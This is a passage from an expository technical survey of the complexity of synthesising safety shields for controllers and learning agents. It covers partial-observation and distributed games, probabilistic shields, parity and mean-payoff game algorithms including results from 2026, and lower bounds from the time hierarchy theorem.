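In the door game, K is first {Start} and then {L, R}. If the robot takes the left door, K becomes either {Start} or {Fall}.

These sets are the states of the knowledge game, in which the controller sees everything. A set is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. The controller wins the original game exactly when it wins the knowledge game, so running the attractor algorithm on the knowledge game solves both. The shield permits an action in K if every set that could follow lies in the winning region. John Reif introduced this construction for safety games, and *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) extended it to other objectives.

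A game with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is about 10^181 for the 602-state water tank. Far fewer sets may occur in practice. For example, if a tank has 100 levels and a faulty gauge means the controller only knows that the water is within some range of consecutive levels, there are 5,050 possible ranges.

Knowing more never hurts the controller, so if it can win from a set of possible states, it can also win from every subset. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the maximal winning sets. This often saves memory, but Doyen and Raskin show that computing even one backward step with this representation is NP-hard.

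### Why the exponential cost is unavoidable

Safety games with partial observation are EXPTIME-complete even if the input lists every state and move. A short proof of hardness adapts a device from Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. The proof modifies the counter-free reduction to succinct games, in which the environment makes the existential choices of an alternating Turing machine M, the controller makes the universal ones, and accepting states are unsafe. M again has polynomially many tape cells, but the game stores the contents of only one of them, along with M's state and the position of the head. The environment chooses this watched cell at the start, and the controller never learns which one it is. Each round has three steps:

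1. The controller announces the symbol under the head. If the head is at the watched cell and the announcement is wrong, the controller loses.
2. The player whose turn it is selects M's next move, and both players see it.
3. The game updates M's state and the head, and also the watched cell if M has just written on it.

A controller that stores the whole tape and outputs every symbol correctly can win exactly when M does not accept, as before. If it outputs a wrong symbol, it loses, because that symbol's cell might be the watched one.

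For a machine with 30 cells, 4 symbols and 8 states, this game has 30 · 30 · 4 · 8 = 28,800 states, times a small factor for the steps within a round. The tape can have about 10^18 different contents. Each game state records a single cell, but the controller has to consider 30 possible states, one for each cell that might be the watched one, and together these record the whole tape.

The same proof gives a higher bound for succinct games. Latches can store the number of the watched cell in binary, so about 2n latches, plus a few for the symbol and M's state, are enough for a tape of 2^n cells. This makes the problem 2EXPTIME-hard, as in the proof for LTL. For the upper bound, a game with v latches has at most 2^v states and fewer than 2^(2^v) sets of states, so the knowledge construction takes doubly exponential time. Succinct safety games with partial observation are therefore 2EXPTIME-complete,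 like LTL synthesis. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984) had already found doubly exponential complexity for games with short rules, and Rintanen proved it for plans that must reach a goal.

The lower bound for safety games on explicit graphs remained open until *On the Power of Imperfect Information* (Berwanger and Doyen, 2008) proved it by a different method. The proof uses small hidden loops as counters, which also show how much memory a controller may need. In a variant of the construction, the environment secretly places a token on one of three circular tracks with 2, 3 and 5 positions. The token moves one position per round, and the controller sees nothing. In each round the controller must either name a track or ring a bell. Naming a track is unsafe if the token is completing a lap of it, and ringing the bell is unsafe unless the token is completing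 a lap.

In every 30th round, a lap ends on all three tracks, so the controller has to ring. In all other rounds, it has to name a track on which no lap ends. It therefore needs at least 30 memory states for a game with only 10 track positions. If the track lengths are the first ten primes, the game has 129 positions and the controller needs about 6.5 billion memory states.

Games with imperfect information can be hard even when their graphs are simple. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) proves EXPTIME-hardness for such reachability games on graphs with directed path-width at most 3, which are close to acyclic.

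A controller that sees nothing at all has an easier problem to solve than one that sees a little, although it wins fewer games. It has to fix its actions in advance, so its knowledge follows a single path. Savitch's method can search for this path, storing one bit per state for each set. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether the controller wins a safety game:

| What the controller sees | Explicit graph | Succinct game |
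|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Linear time, P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nothing | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

### Does it matter how likely each state is?

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as random. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next states. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state directly and receives only observations that give partial information about it.

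Deciding whether some policy in a POMDP avoids all bad states with probability 1 is the same problem as deciding whether some policy avoids them in a game where an opponent chooses the outcomes. A policy that reaches a bad state does so after a finite number of steps, and any finite sequence of possible events has a probability above zero. A policy therefore fails if it allows even one such sequence to end in a bad state, so it must be safe against everything that could happen.

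For this reason, only the set of possible states matters. Suppose the left door is the correct one 999 times out of 1,000. A robot that always takes it has a 0.1% risk of falling each time, and a 63% risk of falling at least once over 1,000 passes. The set of possible states is still {L, R}, so neither door is certain to be safe. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) shows that only this set matters even if the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1.

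Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) note in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. A safe policy may need exponential memory.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) point out in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that a shield can update the set of possible states from the graph alone. The designer therefore needs to know which transitions are possible but does not have to measure their probabilities.

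According to *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024), if no policy is certain to be safe, policies cannot bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero either. This follows from the attractor. In such a POMDP with n states, for any fixed choice of actions, some sequence of at most 2^n steps leads to an accident. If every possible transition has probability at least p, the risk is at least p^(2^n). This number can be too small to matter in practice, but a shield that must guarantee safety with certainty will still not operate.

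Tracking only the set of states the system might be in is not enough if the designer accepts some risk. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which the system moves at random to state 1 or state 2, which look alike. State 2 is always safe, while state 1 may lead to an accident at any step, so the system has a real chance of staying safe forever. But a program that tracks only the set {1, 2} and treats such sets as states of an ordinary MDP will calculate that an accident eventually happens with probability 1, because one is possible at every step. Whether some policy can keep a POMDP safe with at least a given probability is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every input, however long it runs.

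### Two controllers that see different things

Suppose two controllers each receive one private input bit, x₁ or x₂, and each output one bit, y₁ or y₂. Their outputs must differ exactly when both inputs are 1. A single controller that sees both inputs can do this, but two separate controllers cannot. The outputs have to agree for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, which forces each controller to give the same output whatever its input. The outputs then also agree for 11, where they should differ.

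With longer runs, the problem becomes undecidable. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every LTL specification, whether two controllers that do not communicate can satisfy it together.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Synthesis for LTL Fragments*, give a proof in which both controllers print the computation of an ordinary Turing machine M. In a simplified version, the environment privately tells each controller when to start printing its next configuration, symbol by symbol. The specification has three parts:

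- Each controller's first configuration is M's starting configuration.
- If one controller starts its next configuration just as the other starts the one before it, the first must print the successor of what the second prints.
- Neither controller ever prints a halting state.

A small automaton can check these rules. It tracks whether one controller is a configuration ahead and stops checking if the gap grows larger. It only has to remember the last few symbols to compare two configurations, because the controllers print corresponding symbols at almost the same time.

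Neither controller can tell when the other is one configuration behind. If both always print their k-th configuration correctly, each must also print the next one correctly, since the other might be printing the k-th then. By induction, both must print M's true computation forever. Suitable controllers therefore exist exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether M halts for every M. Unlike in the earlier reductions, the tape's length needs no fixed limit, because the controllers print the tape and the game does not have to store it.

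The specification in this proof is a safety property with a deterministic automaton, which is the usual input for a shield. The problem is therefore undecidable even on an explicit graph. Chatterjee and colleagues prove with a similar reduction that it remains undecidable when the controllers are limited to finite memory.

### Which arrangements of controllers remain decidable?

The problem is decidable if the controllers can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as all those below it. One example is a pipeline, in which only the first controller receives input from the environment and each passes messages to the next. The first controller can work out everything the later ones will receive.

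Finkbeiner describes the criterion for decidability, which he and Sven Schewe found in 2005. Synthesis is undecidable exactly when the arrangement contains an information fork, meaning two controllers that can each receive information from the environment that the other cannot deduce. In a ring where neighbours exchange messages in both directions and the environment occupies one place, synthesis is still decidable with four controllers but not with five.

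For arrangements without a fork, the algorithm groups the controllers by how much they know and eliminates one group at a time, starting with the best informed. Its complexity is nonelementary in the number of controllers. *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* shows that this growth is unavoidable for games whose players can be ranked by how much they know, since each additional group of equally informed players adds another exponential to the complexity.

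Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Semi-Automatic Distributed Synthesis*, ask the user to split the specification into one requirement per controller, which that controller must guarantee however the others behave. If two processes share a resource, for example, each might be required to use it only when it has permission and to release it afterwards. A program can then synthesize each controller separately. A suitable split exists whenever suitable controllers do, but no algorithm can always find such a split or report that there is none.

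### Simpler rules for several controllers

Restricting the specification can make the problem decidable for every arrangement. In the simplest case, the specification is GQ, where Q is a Boolean formula about the current inputs and outputs. Memory doesn't help here, so each controller can be a table that gives its outputs for every combination of its inputs. An algorithm can guess the tables, which have exponentially many rows, and check them against all inputs, so the problem is in NEXP.

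Chatterjee and colleagues prove that it is also NEXP-hard, by a reduction from formulas such as

∀x₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₁(x₁) ∃y₂(x₂) φ,

where y₁ may depend only on x₁ and y₂ only on x₂. The problem remains NEXP-complete if the specification also contains assumptions of the form GP and goals that must hold eventually or infinitely often.

When the operator X is added, decidability again depends on how the controllers are connected. For rules of the form α ∧ Gψ, where ψ contains only X, the problem is in EXPSPACE if each controller exchanges signals only with the environment and no two share an input. If a third controller receives the inputs of both the others, the problem is undecidable. The third controller can compute what the other two print, and it can then output the state of the automaton that checks them, so short rules about consecutive steps are enough to express the whole undecidability proof.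 Without the third controller, no controller has the information needed to keep track of that automaton.

### One central shield or several separate ones?

A central shield that sees the joint state of all agents and can change all their actions is a single controller, however many agents there are, so the undecidability theorem does not apply to it. The bounds for ordinary safety games apply instead. If a central shield sees only part of the state, the bounds for partial observation apply. The difficulty is the size of the joint game, since ten robots with 100 positions each have 10^20 joint states. Separate shields that share all their observations at every step are equivalent to a central one.

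Separate shields that all see the full state also avoid undecidability, because they can compute the same central strategy in advance and each carry out its own part. But they may have to be stricter than a central shield. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a narrow corridor. A central shield can let either robot enter as long as the other waits. Separate shields cannot leave both free to enter, because both might do so at once, so the designer has to decide in advance which one must wait.

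The undecidability theorem applies to separate shields that have private observations and do not communicate. Designers can still build such shields if they accept a method that sometimes fails to find a solution. For example, a program can limit each shield to k memory states and try every combination, as in bounded LTL synthesis. Carr and colleagues mention shields by Melcer and colleagues that need no communication, and others by Brorholt and colleagues that rely on assumptions about the other agents' behavior.

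## What changes when the requirement involves chance or goes beyond safety?

Sometimes every action carries a small risk, so no shield can rule out an accident. The designer can instead limit the probability of an accident. If the controller sees the whole state, as in a Markov decision process (MDP), an algorithm can compute the lowest achievable risk in time polynomial in the size of the explicit model. No algorithm can always decide whether a given limit is achievable when the controller sees only part of the state.

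### The risk of an accident as a linear program

Let P(s, a, t) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state t. Let x(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from s. These values satisfy three rules:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe.
- x(s) = 0 if some policy is certain to avoid the unsafe states from s.
- x(s) = minₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every other state.

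A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear inequalities. To find the risks, an algorithm fixes the values from the first two rules and then maximises the sum of all x(s), subject to

x(s) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every remaining state s and every action a.

The inequalities keep x(s) from exceeding the minimum in the third rule, and the maximisation raises it to that minimum. The algorithm must first find the states with risk 0. Otherwise, a safe state that the system never leaves would only have the inequality x(s) ≤ x(s), which allows x(s) = 1.

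Consider a drone with three states: flying, landed and crashed. While flying in strong wind, it has two actions:

- Land now: it lands safely with probability 95% and crashes with probability 5%.
- Wait: it lands safely with probability 49%, stays in the air with probability 50% and crashes with probability 1%.

If x is the risk in the flying state, the inequalities are x ≤ 0.05 and x ≤ 0.01 + 0.5x. The second simplifies to x ≤ 0.02, so the lowest risk is 2%, and the drone achieves it by waiting until it lands.

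Another method, value iteration, starts with a risk of 0 in every state that is not unsafe and applies the third rule repeatedly. For the drone this gives 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on, halving the distance to 0.02 at each step. But if waiting left the drone in the air with probability 1 − 2^(−50), the method could need about 2^50 steps, although that probability takes only about 50 bits to write down. Linear programming avoids this problem because the ellipsoid and interior-point methods solve the linear program for MDPs in polynomial time (Ye, 2023).

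### What a probabilistic shield permits

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) build a shield from these risks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. An action's value is the risk of an accident if the agent takes it now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits an action if its value, multiplied by a parameter δ between 0 and 1, is no more than the lowest value of any action in that state. It permits only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. For the drone, waiting has the value 0.02 and landing now has 0.05, so a shield with δ = 0.5 blocks landing, because 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, which is more than 0.02.

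The shield always leaves the safest action available, but it does not limit the total risk. Suppose the drone can also circle, which crashes it with probability 1.5% and otherwise leaves it in the air. The value of circling is 0.015 + 0.985 · 0.02, or about 0.035, so the shield with δ = 0.5 permits it, even though an agent that circles forever will crash with probability 1.

Safety games avoid this problem because every combination of permitted moves is safe. The value of a risky action depends on how the agent behaves later, but the shield computes it by assuming that the agent will then behave as safely as possible. To limit the total risk, the shield would also have to track how much risk the agent has already taken.

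### Certainty needs only graph search

If the designer demands a risk of exactly 0, an algorithm can ignore the probabilities, as in a POMDP, and treat chance as an opponent. The states with x(s) = 0 are exactly the winning region of the safety game in which the environment picks the outcome of each action, and the attractor algorithm finds them in linear time. The drone's flying state is outside this region because both of its original actions can end in a crash.

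The same argument applies to models described by state variables. If coin tosses set the environment's inputs in a succinct safety game, the game becomes a succinct MDP, and the controller wins the game exactly when the lowest risk in the MDP is 0. Deciding whether this lowest risk is below a given limit is therefore EXPTIME-hard. An algorithm can write out the whole model and solve its linear program in exponential time, so the problem is EXPTIME-complete, like solving the safety game.

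Jansen and colleagues reduce the number of variables by separating safety from rewards. In their warehouse and arcade examples, the agent earns a reward the first time it passes certain places, so a full model needs one bit for each of these places. The model used to compute the shield omits these bits because they don't affect safety. It keeps only the position of every agent and whose turn it is. With 100 positions, one controlled agent and four others, it still has 5 · 100^5 states, or 50 billion.

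### Goals, recurrence and averages

A controller that does nothing is often safe, so designers may also want to require progress. The table lists the usual winning conditions for games on explicit graphs with n states and m moves:

| Game | The controller wins if | Example | Best known time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | the play never enters an unsafe state | avoid collisions | O(m) |
| Reachability | the play reaches a goal | land | O(m) |
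| Büchi | the play visits accepting states infinitely often | keep returning to the charger | O(n²) |
| Parity | the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even | any LTL formula | polynomial |
| Mean-payoff | the long-run average of the weights on the moves is high enough | use little energy per step | polynomial |
| Simple stochastic | the probability of reaching a goal is at least 1/2, despite an opponent and random moves | land despite wind and other aircraft | polynomial |

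The last three bounds date from November 2026. Until then, whether any of these games had a polynomial-time algorithm was a famous open question.

A reachability game is a safety game with the players' roles exchanged, so the attractor algorithm solves it too. To solve a Büchi game, an algorithm first computes the controller's attractor to the accepting states. From any state outside this attractor, the environment can avoid the accepting states forever. The algorithm removes these states and all others from which the environment can force the play into them, then repeats on the rest of the graph. Each round takes linear time and removes at least one state, so the total running time is O(n · m). Krishnendu Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger later reduced this to O(n²).

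The parity condition is the most general of the conditions without weights or probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) explains that the deterministic parity automata used for LTL can express every ω-regular requirement, a class that includes those that usually arise in verification. A Büchi game is the special case of a parity game in which accepting states are numbered 0 and all others 1.

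### Why these games were unlikely to be NP-complete

In parity and mean-payoff games, the winner always has a memoryless winning strategy, which is a table with one move per state. Once the controller's table is fixed, only the environment has choices left, and its best reply can be found by analyzing cycles in a graph. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them from scratch*, explain how to do this for mean-payoff games in polynomial time, by finding the cycle with the best average weight.

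A winning table is therefore a short certificate that the controller wins, which places the problem in NP. The environment's table is a short certificate that the controller loses, so the problem is also in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. If deciding the winner of one of these games were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Marcin Jurdziński strengthened the result in 1998 by showing that the certificates can be made unique.

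Jurdziński also showed how to turn a parity game into a mean-payoff game. If the game has n states and the numbers go up to k, every move out of a state with number p gets a weight of size n^(k−p), positive if p is even and negative if p is odd. With ten states and the numbers 1 to 4, the weights are −1,000, 100, −10 and 1. If a cycle passes each state at most once and includes a state with the number 1, its other states number at most nine and together add at most 900, so the total is negative. In the same way, the smallest number on any such cycle decides the sign of its average.

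Mean-payoff games were difficult because their weights can be large. Suppose each move in a game with n states changes the charge of a battery by at most W units. Given enough initial charge, the controller can keep the battery from running out exactly when it can keep the average change nonnegative. A capacity of n · W units is always enough, so an algorithm can add the charge level to the state and solve an ordinary safety game with about n² · W states. This is fast when W is 10, but when W is a billion, a graph with a thousand states becomes a safety game with 10^15 states, even though each weight takes only about 30 bits to write down.

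Actions are also harder to find than in a safety game, where the table of permitted actions follows almost immediately from the winning region. In a mean-payoff game, computing the best achievable average from every state may not identify the moves that achieve it. A move can lead to a state with the same value and still be wrong, because a player who keeps repeating it never collects the payoff. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding the optimal moves from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. Knowing one player's optimal strategy does not make it easier to find the other's.

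### The quasipolynomial algorithm of 2017

In 2017, Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a much faster algorithm for parity games. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes its running time as near-polynomial. More precisely, it is quasipolynomial, meaning 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n.

The algorithm monitors the play for a list of more than n moments such that the smallest number between each moment and the next is even. Two of these moments must be at the same state, so the play contains a cycle whose smallest number is even. If the controller follows a memoryless winning strategy, every cycle has this property, so such a list eventually appears. If the environment follows a memoryless winning strategy, the smallest number in every cycle is odd, so no such list appears. This turns the parity game into a reachability game in which the controller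 tries to complete the list.

The algorithm keeps at most one number for each list length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because storing the list itself would take too much memory. It updates these numbers roughly as a binary counter carries digits. In a game with n states and k different numbers, this record has about k^(log₂ n) possible values, which equals n^(log₂ k). For a million states and ten numbers, that is about 10^20, compared with 10^60 for the older bound of n^k.

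### A polynomial-time algorithm that fails

In November 2025, van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced an algorithm for parity games that runs in O(n² · (n + m)) time. It repeatedly uses attractors to find a region in which one player wins, then removes that region. The running time is polynomial, but the algorithm gives a wrong answer for this game with five states:

- a has the number 2 and leads to b.
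- b has the number 1, and the controller can move to a or c.
- c has the number 0 and leads to d.
- d and e have the number 3 and lead to each other.

The environment wins from every state. If the controller keeps moving between a and b, the smallest recurring number is 1. If it moves to c, the play eventually stays in d and e, where the only number is 3.

The algorithm first looks for a region in which the controller wins. It collects the even-numbered states a and c, along with b, from which the controller can reach them. Since b has an odd number, the algorithm keeps b only if the controller can force the play from there to a smaller even number, which the controller can do by moving to c. The algorithm then removes c, because c leads to d and the play never returns. It does not test b again, even though b passed only because of c, so it wrongly returns {a, b} as a region where the controller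 wins.

The paper's proof that every such region is winning overlooks this case. Eleven months later, researchers still credited parity games only with quasipolynomial algorithms.

### The results of autumn 2026

The 2017 methods did not carry over to mean-payoff games, where the weights can be far larger than the number of states. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) solved these games and simple stochastic games in quasipolynomial time. It treats the values of all d states as one point in a d-dimensional cube. A function f updates this point by recomputing each state's value from those of its successors and shrinking the result slightly, by a factor of 1 − γ. The true values are the only point that f leaves unchanged.

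Applying f again and again leads to this point, but it can take about 1/γ steps, and γ may be exponentially small. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm instead keeps a cube that contains the solution and repeatedly cuts an eighth off its width in every dimension. To decide which side to cut, it solves smaller problems with at most half the dimensions and combines many unreliable answers by majority vote. For an error of at most ε, the number of steps is at most

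(log(1/(γε)))^(C · log² d)

for some constant C. The previous exponent was about √d · log d.

OpenAI obtained similar results at the same time with an unreleased model. The catalogue of that model's results, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, these algorithms use the fact that raising the value of one state never lowers that of another, whereas their own method does not need this property.

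Programs often solve such games by strategy iteration, which starts with any strategy and keeps improving it. This can take exponential time but is usually fast. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) helps to explain why. It proves that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to the weights of any game. Slow cases are therefore rare, and slightly changing their weights usually makes them fast to solve.

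### Does fast linear programming solve the games?

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method had already shown that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic operations grew with the number of bits in the coefficients. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, that number depends only on the number of variables and inequalities. The number of operations needed to compute the exact risk for an explicit MDP therefore no longer depends on how precisely the designer states the probabilities.

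A two-player game does not translate into a linear program as directly as an MDP does, because the controller's states need a minimum and the environment's states a maximum, and a single objective cannot push some values up and others down. *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming* (Schewe, 2009) avoids this problem. In outline, it replaces each value x with y = B^x for a very large base B, so adding a weight w to x multiplies y by B^w. A minimum becomes a set of inequalities, as before, and a maximum becomes a sum, because the largest of several such powers almost equals their sum.

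The coefficients in Schewe's program can be very large. A weight w of a billion takes 30 bits to write down, but the coefficient B^w takes at least a billion bits. A strongly polynomial algorithm solves the program with polynomially many operations, but a single operation on numbers of this length can take a billion steps. The new algorithm and Schewe's reduction together therefore do not prove that the games are in P. Proving it this way would require a method of calculating with these numbers without writing them out.

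*Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility* (Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, 2024) avoids the long coefficients by reducing the games to semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs. The reduction takes polynomial time, but at the time nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding exactly whether a semidefinite program has a solution.

A separate result puts simple stochastic games, mean-payoff games and parity games in P. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, alongside the new algorithm for linear programs. Simple stochastic games are of this kind, and mean-payoff and parity games reduce to them in polynomial time, as Soleymani and Farina describe. Papers from only a month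 earlier still called whether these games are in P a major open problem.

### What this changes for a shield

The new algorithms do not speed up computing a shield that enforces only safety, because the attractor algorithm already solves safety games in linear time. They also do not change the lower bounds for succinct games and LTL, because even a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would take time polynomial in the number of states, which can be exponential in the number of variables.

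For LTL, the older bound of N^k for a parity game with N states was doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and so is N³. The improvement is still large on paper. The following figures are for a parity game with 30 variables, which can have about a billion states, and ten different numbers:

| Method | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| Older parity algorithms, N^k | 10^90 |
| Quasipolynomial algorithm, N^(log₂ k) | 10^30 |
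| A cubic algorithm, N³ | 10^27 |
| Attractor algorithm, for safety only | 10^9 |

At a billion steps per second, a cubic algorithm would need about 30 billion years, while the attractor algorithm would need a few seconds. Each additional variable multiplies the cubic algorithm's running time by eight and the attractor algorithm's by two. The new results could help most when the model is small enough to write out but the goal is demanding, such as when a robot with ten thousand states has to limit its average energy use and the weights have many digits.

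## Which bounds are proved outright, and which rested on conjectures?

The new algorithms for parity and mean-payoff games settled questions that had been open for decades. But no algorithm can beat the exponential lower bound for succinct safety games or the doubly exponential lower bound for LTL synthesis, because both follow from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965.

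The theorem concerns two time limits, f and g. If g(N) grows faster than f(N) · log f(N), then some problem has an algorithm that runs in time g but none that runs in time f. (A program must also be able to compute g(N) within g(N) steps, which is true of all the usual limits.)

### A program that contradicts every fast program

For f(N) = 2^N and g(N) = 4^N, the proof constructs a program D. Its input w is the text of some program p, followed by any amount of padding. If w has length N, D does the following:

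1. It simulates p on the input w and counts its own steps.
2. If p answers before the count reaches 4^N, D gives the opposite answer.
3. If the count reaches 4^N first, D stops and answers "no".

D always stops after roughly 4^N steps, so the yes-or-no problem that it solves is in EXPTIME.

Suppose p solves the same problem. D can simulate s steps of p in at most a · s · log s steps, where a depends only on p. If p answered within 2^N steps, D would need at most a · N · 2^N steps, which is less than 4^N once w is long enough. D would then finish the simulation and give the opposite answer, so p would be wrong about w. A correct p must therefore take more than 2^N steps on every sufficiently long padded copy of its own text, and there are infinitely many such copies.

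This is a diagonal argument. In a table with one row for each program and one column for each program's text, D differs from each fast program in the cell where that program's row and column meet.

### From the theorem to games and formulas

Let B be any EXPTIME-complete problem. Some polynomial-time reduction turns D's problem into B, and for some k it takes at most N^k steps, so it produces an input of length at most N^k. Choose any positive c below 1/k. Suppose an algorithm solved B within 2^(M^c) steps on all but finitely many inputs, where M is the length of the input. Together with the reduction, it would solve D's problem in about

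N^k + 2^(N^(kc))

steps. Since kc is less than 1, this is below 2^N for large N, which contradicts the theorem. Every algorithm for B therefore needs more than 2^(M^c) steps on infinitely many inputs.

For 2EXPTIME, the proof replaces 2^N with 2^(2^N) and lets D run for (2^(2^N))^2 steps. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 2^(2^(M^c)) for every 2EXPTIME-complete problem, including LTL realizability.

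These bounds would survive a proof that P equals NP, because their proofs don't depend on any problem in NP being hard. Such a result would still make some synthesis problems easier. For example, NEXP would equal EXPTIME, so an algorithm could design several controllers for a rule of the form GQ in singly exponential time, but not in polynomial time, because NEXP-complete problems are at least as hard as EXPTIME-complete ones. Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

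### Bounds that assume two classes differ

Other hardness results have consequences for running time only if two complexity classes differ:

| Problem | Hardness | Consequence | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game on an explicit graph | P-complete | No fast parallel algorithm | P ≠ NC |
| One backward step under partial observation, storing only maximal sets | NP-hard | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
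| Invariant checking for a circuit | PSPACE-complete | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Succinct safety game | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential time | None |
| LTL realizability | 2EXPTIME-complete | Doubly exponential time | None |

The hypothesis for invariant checking, P ≠ PSPACE, is weaker than P ≠ NP because PSPACE contains NP. Neither hypothesis implies that the problems take exponential time. To conclude that from NP-hardness, researchers assumed the stronger exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

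### Finer bounds for explicit graphs

The difference between n² and n³ steps matters a great deal for a graph with a million states, but complexity classes such as P do not distinguish between them. Proofs that a polynomial-time problem needs more than linear time are extremely rare. Researchers therefore pick a well-studied problem, assume that its known algorithms are nearly optimal, and reduce that problem to the one they are studying.

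*Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) proves two conditional lower bounds, one for dense graphs and one for sparse graphs. In these games, the controller has to visit each of k target sets infinitely often, like a robot that must keep returning to each of k rooms. On a graph with n states and m moves, the basic algorithm takes O(k · n · m) time, and the paper's algorithm takes O(k · n²).

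The bound for dense graphs comes from triangle detection, the problem of finding three vertices a, b and c with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a. The game has a start state and four copies of the given graph's vertices. The environment makes all the moves. In each round it moves from the start state to the first copy, follows edges of the graph into the second, third and fourth copies, and then returns to the start. Each vertex v has one target set, which contains every state in the first and fourth copies except the two that represent v. The environment can avoid this set forever only by passing through v in both of those copies on every round, so it wins exactly when the graph has a triangle.

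The game has about 4n states and n target sets. An algorithm that solved such games in O(n^(3−ε)) time for some ε > 0 could also find triangles in that time. The hypothesis is that no "combinatorial" algorithm can find triangles that quickly. The term has no exact definition, but it excludes algorithms that use fast matrix multiplication. An equivalent hypothesis is that no combinatorial algorithm can multiply two n × n matrices of 0s and 1s in that time.

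The bound for sparse graphs comes from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two sets of N vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to decide whether some vector u in the first set and some v in the second have no position where both contain a 1. For example, 1100 and 0010 are orthogonal, while 1100 and 0110 are not. In the game:

- The environment picks a vector u from the first set.
- The controller picks a position where u has a 1, and then a vector from the second set that also has a 1 there.
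- The play returns to the start, and the controller must visit every vector in the second set infinitely often.

If u is orthogonal to v, the environment can pick u every time, and the controller never reaches v. If no such pair exists, the controller can reach any vector in every round, so it can visit them all in turn. The vectors need only be slightly longer than log N, so the graph has little more than N moves. An O(m^(2−ε)) algorithm for the game would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem in about N^(2−ε) steps, contradicting the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

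If the conjecture is true, these recurring goals are computationally harder in a hostile environment than in a random one. When the environment is random, modelled as an MDP, an algorithm can decide in O(m^1.5) time on sparse graphs whether some policy achieves all the goals with probability 1.

Similar bounds apply to an unusual safety requirement, such as that at least one of a machine's k backup units must never fail. Requiring that none of the units ever fail would be an ordinary safety problem, because the unsafe states of all units can be combined into one set. For the weaker requirement, the known method solves a separate problem for each unit, which takes O(k · m) time even if the controller makes every move. Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues (2016) showed in *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* that, if the triangle hypothesis is true, no combinatorial algorithm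 can do much better on dense graphs. In an MDP, O(k · m) time is still enough if the policy must guarantee with probability 1 that one particular unit survives, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if chance may decide which unit survives.

### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, cites a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps, which is still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

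In October 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently proved it false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the company has formalized the result in the proof assistant Lean. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments in

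2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

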